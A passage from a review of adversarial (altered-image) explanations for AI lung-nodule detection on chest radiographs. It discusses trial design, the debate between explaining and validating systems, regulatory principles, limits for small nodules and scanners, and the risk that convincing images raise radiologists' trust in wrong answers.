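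A proper trial of real adversarial explanations would be harder to design than one with simulated advice. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of fluid around the lungs, used 18 correct and six incorrect recommendations. Each film always came with the same recommendation, so the effect of wrong advice is hard to separate from the difficulty of the film. Researchers usually solve this by showing the same film with correct advice to some readers and incorrect advice to others. With a real adversarial explanation, they cannot invent the wrong answer, because the altered image has to come from a network that gave that answer. They would need two networks that disagree about the film.

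### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of single decisions cannot give doctors the assurance they want. A heat map may mark the right part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the network found there, and people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. The explanation can also be wrong without any sign of error. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating each system thoroughly, inside and outside the hospital where it was developed, rather than requiring explanations for clinical use. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults and auditing systems.

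Adversarial explanations partly address the first complaint, because an altered image shows a change in brightness or shape as well as a location. The second complaint still applies, because a search can fade the nodule but leave unchanged a marker that the network's output also depended on, and the radiologist would not notice anything wrong.

DeGrave and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and call explainable AI a prerequisite for deployment, because validation can mislead when a shortcut exists at every test hospital. This is a good argument for using explanations in an audit, but it does not show that a doctor needs one for each patient. Another reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation yields an average, while a doctor has to decide about one person. That is true, but an explanation helps only if it distinguishes the network's right answers from its wrong ones,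 and the trial with biased models found no clear sign that explanations did so. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, takes a sensible middle position by treating explanations as information to support a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

In 2024, the US, Canadian and British device regulators issued non-binding joint guiding principles on transparency, which ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category meant to cover many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but these duties do not apply yet. Neither document prescribes heat maps or altered images. Ud Din and colleagues caution regulators that the assumption that any explanation at all improves safety has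 no empirical support.

### Limits specific to nodules

A radiologist who sees a possible nodule wants to know whether it is real and whether it is cancer. An altered film shows what would change the network's output, so it answers neither question. Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2022) describe the usual route to a diagnosis in *Towards Machine Learning-Aided Lung Cancer Clinical Routines*. CT establishes whether there is a nodule, and the main signs of risk on the images are its size, its rate of growth and any spikes along its margin. A biopsy then confirms the disease. Growth cannot appear on a single film. If the search adds spikes to a smooth nodule, the network evidently associates spikes with nodules, but the patient's nodule is still smooth.

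The classes also limit which questions a search can answer. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, some radiologists asked for software that distinguishes between kinds of lesion, such as calcified nodules and soft-tissue masses. Woods and colleagues' network put all nodules in one class, so no choice of target class would show that difference.

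If the network mistakes a blood vessel running towards the viewer for a nodule, the search will fade a round bright spot, just as it would for a real nodule, and the altered film will look equally convincing. The explanation would be faithful, because the network did respond to the spot, but it would not help the radiologist recognise the false alarm. An error caused by a rib crossing next to a nodule is easier to recognise, because the radiologist can see that the change falls in the wrong place.

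Small and faint nodules are difficult for most explanation methods. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM missed or barely marked only three to five lesions in 912 CT images, but these were typically under 3 mm across or low in contrast. Such nodules are far less clear on a radiograph than on CT, and a radiologist can see that one has been removed only in an amplified image of the difference. Amplification makes a faint change look like strong evidence, so the display should state the amplification factor.

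When the network classifies a film as "no nodule", a search towards "nodule" that allows large changes may well draw one somewhere, even in a healthy lung. A radiologist could take the drawing as a hint about where to look. The size of the change needed to switch the classification, compared with the sizes needed on other clear films, would be more informative. An unusually small change would suggest that the film was close to being classified as "nodule", although this would be weak evidence if the network is fragile.

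Differences between scanners affect the explanation as well as the diagnosis. A change of a given RMSE has a greater visual effect on a low-contrast film than on a high-contrast one, so it may fade a nodule on one machine's films and erase it on another's. Woods and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting all films to the same brightness and contrast, but this does not remove differences in sharpness or processing. A hospital that buys a new scanner would have to repeat the audit, because the network may rely on a new shortcut and the existing altered images were made from the old machine's films.

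Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Woods and colleagues' search takes 450 steps, so explaining five candidate points in both directions would take 4,500 steps, or 45 seconds at a hundredth of a second per step. Software could finish this before the radiologist opens the film, and an audit of 1,000 films would take about 12.5 hours. Trying several budgets or networks multiplies these times, but it also multiplies the number of images someone has to look at, and a radiologist's time is scarcer than computing time.

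The greatest risk is that a convincing picture will increase trust in a wrong answer. Wrong AI suggestions can easily mislead radiologists even without a picture. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

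It is less certain whether a good explanation makes this worse. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the software's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its stated reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.087). Radiologists were slightly more confident in false alarms when they saw the videos of Cohen and colleagues, but the difference could have been due to chance. An altered chest film may have a stronger effect, because it shows the supposed nodule disappearing from the patient's own lung. A hospital could reduce the danger by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's answer or the altered film, and by sending patients with doubtful shadows for CT however persuasive the altered film is.
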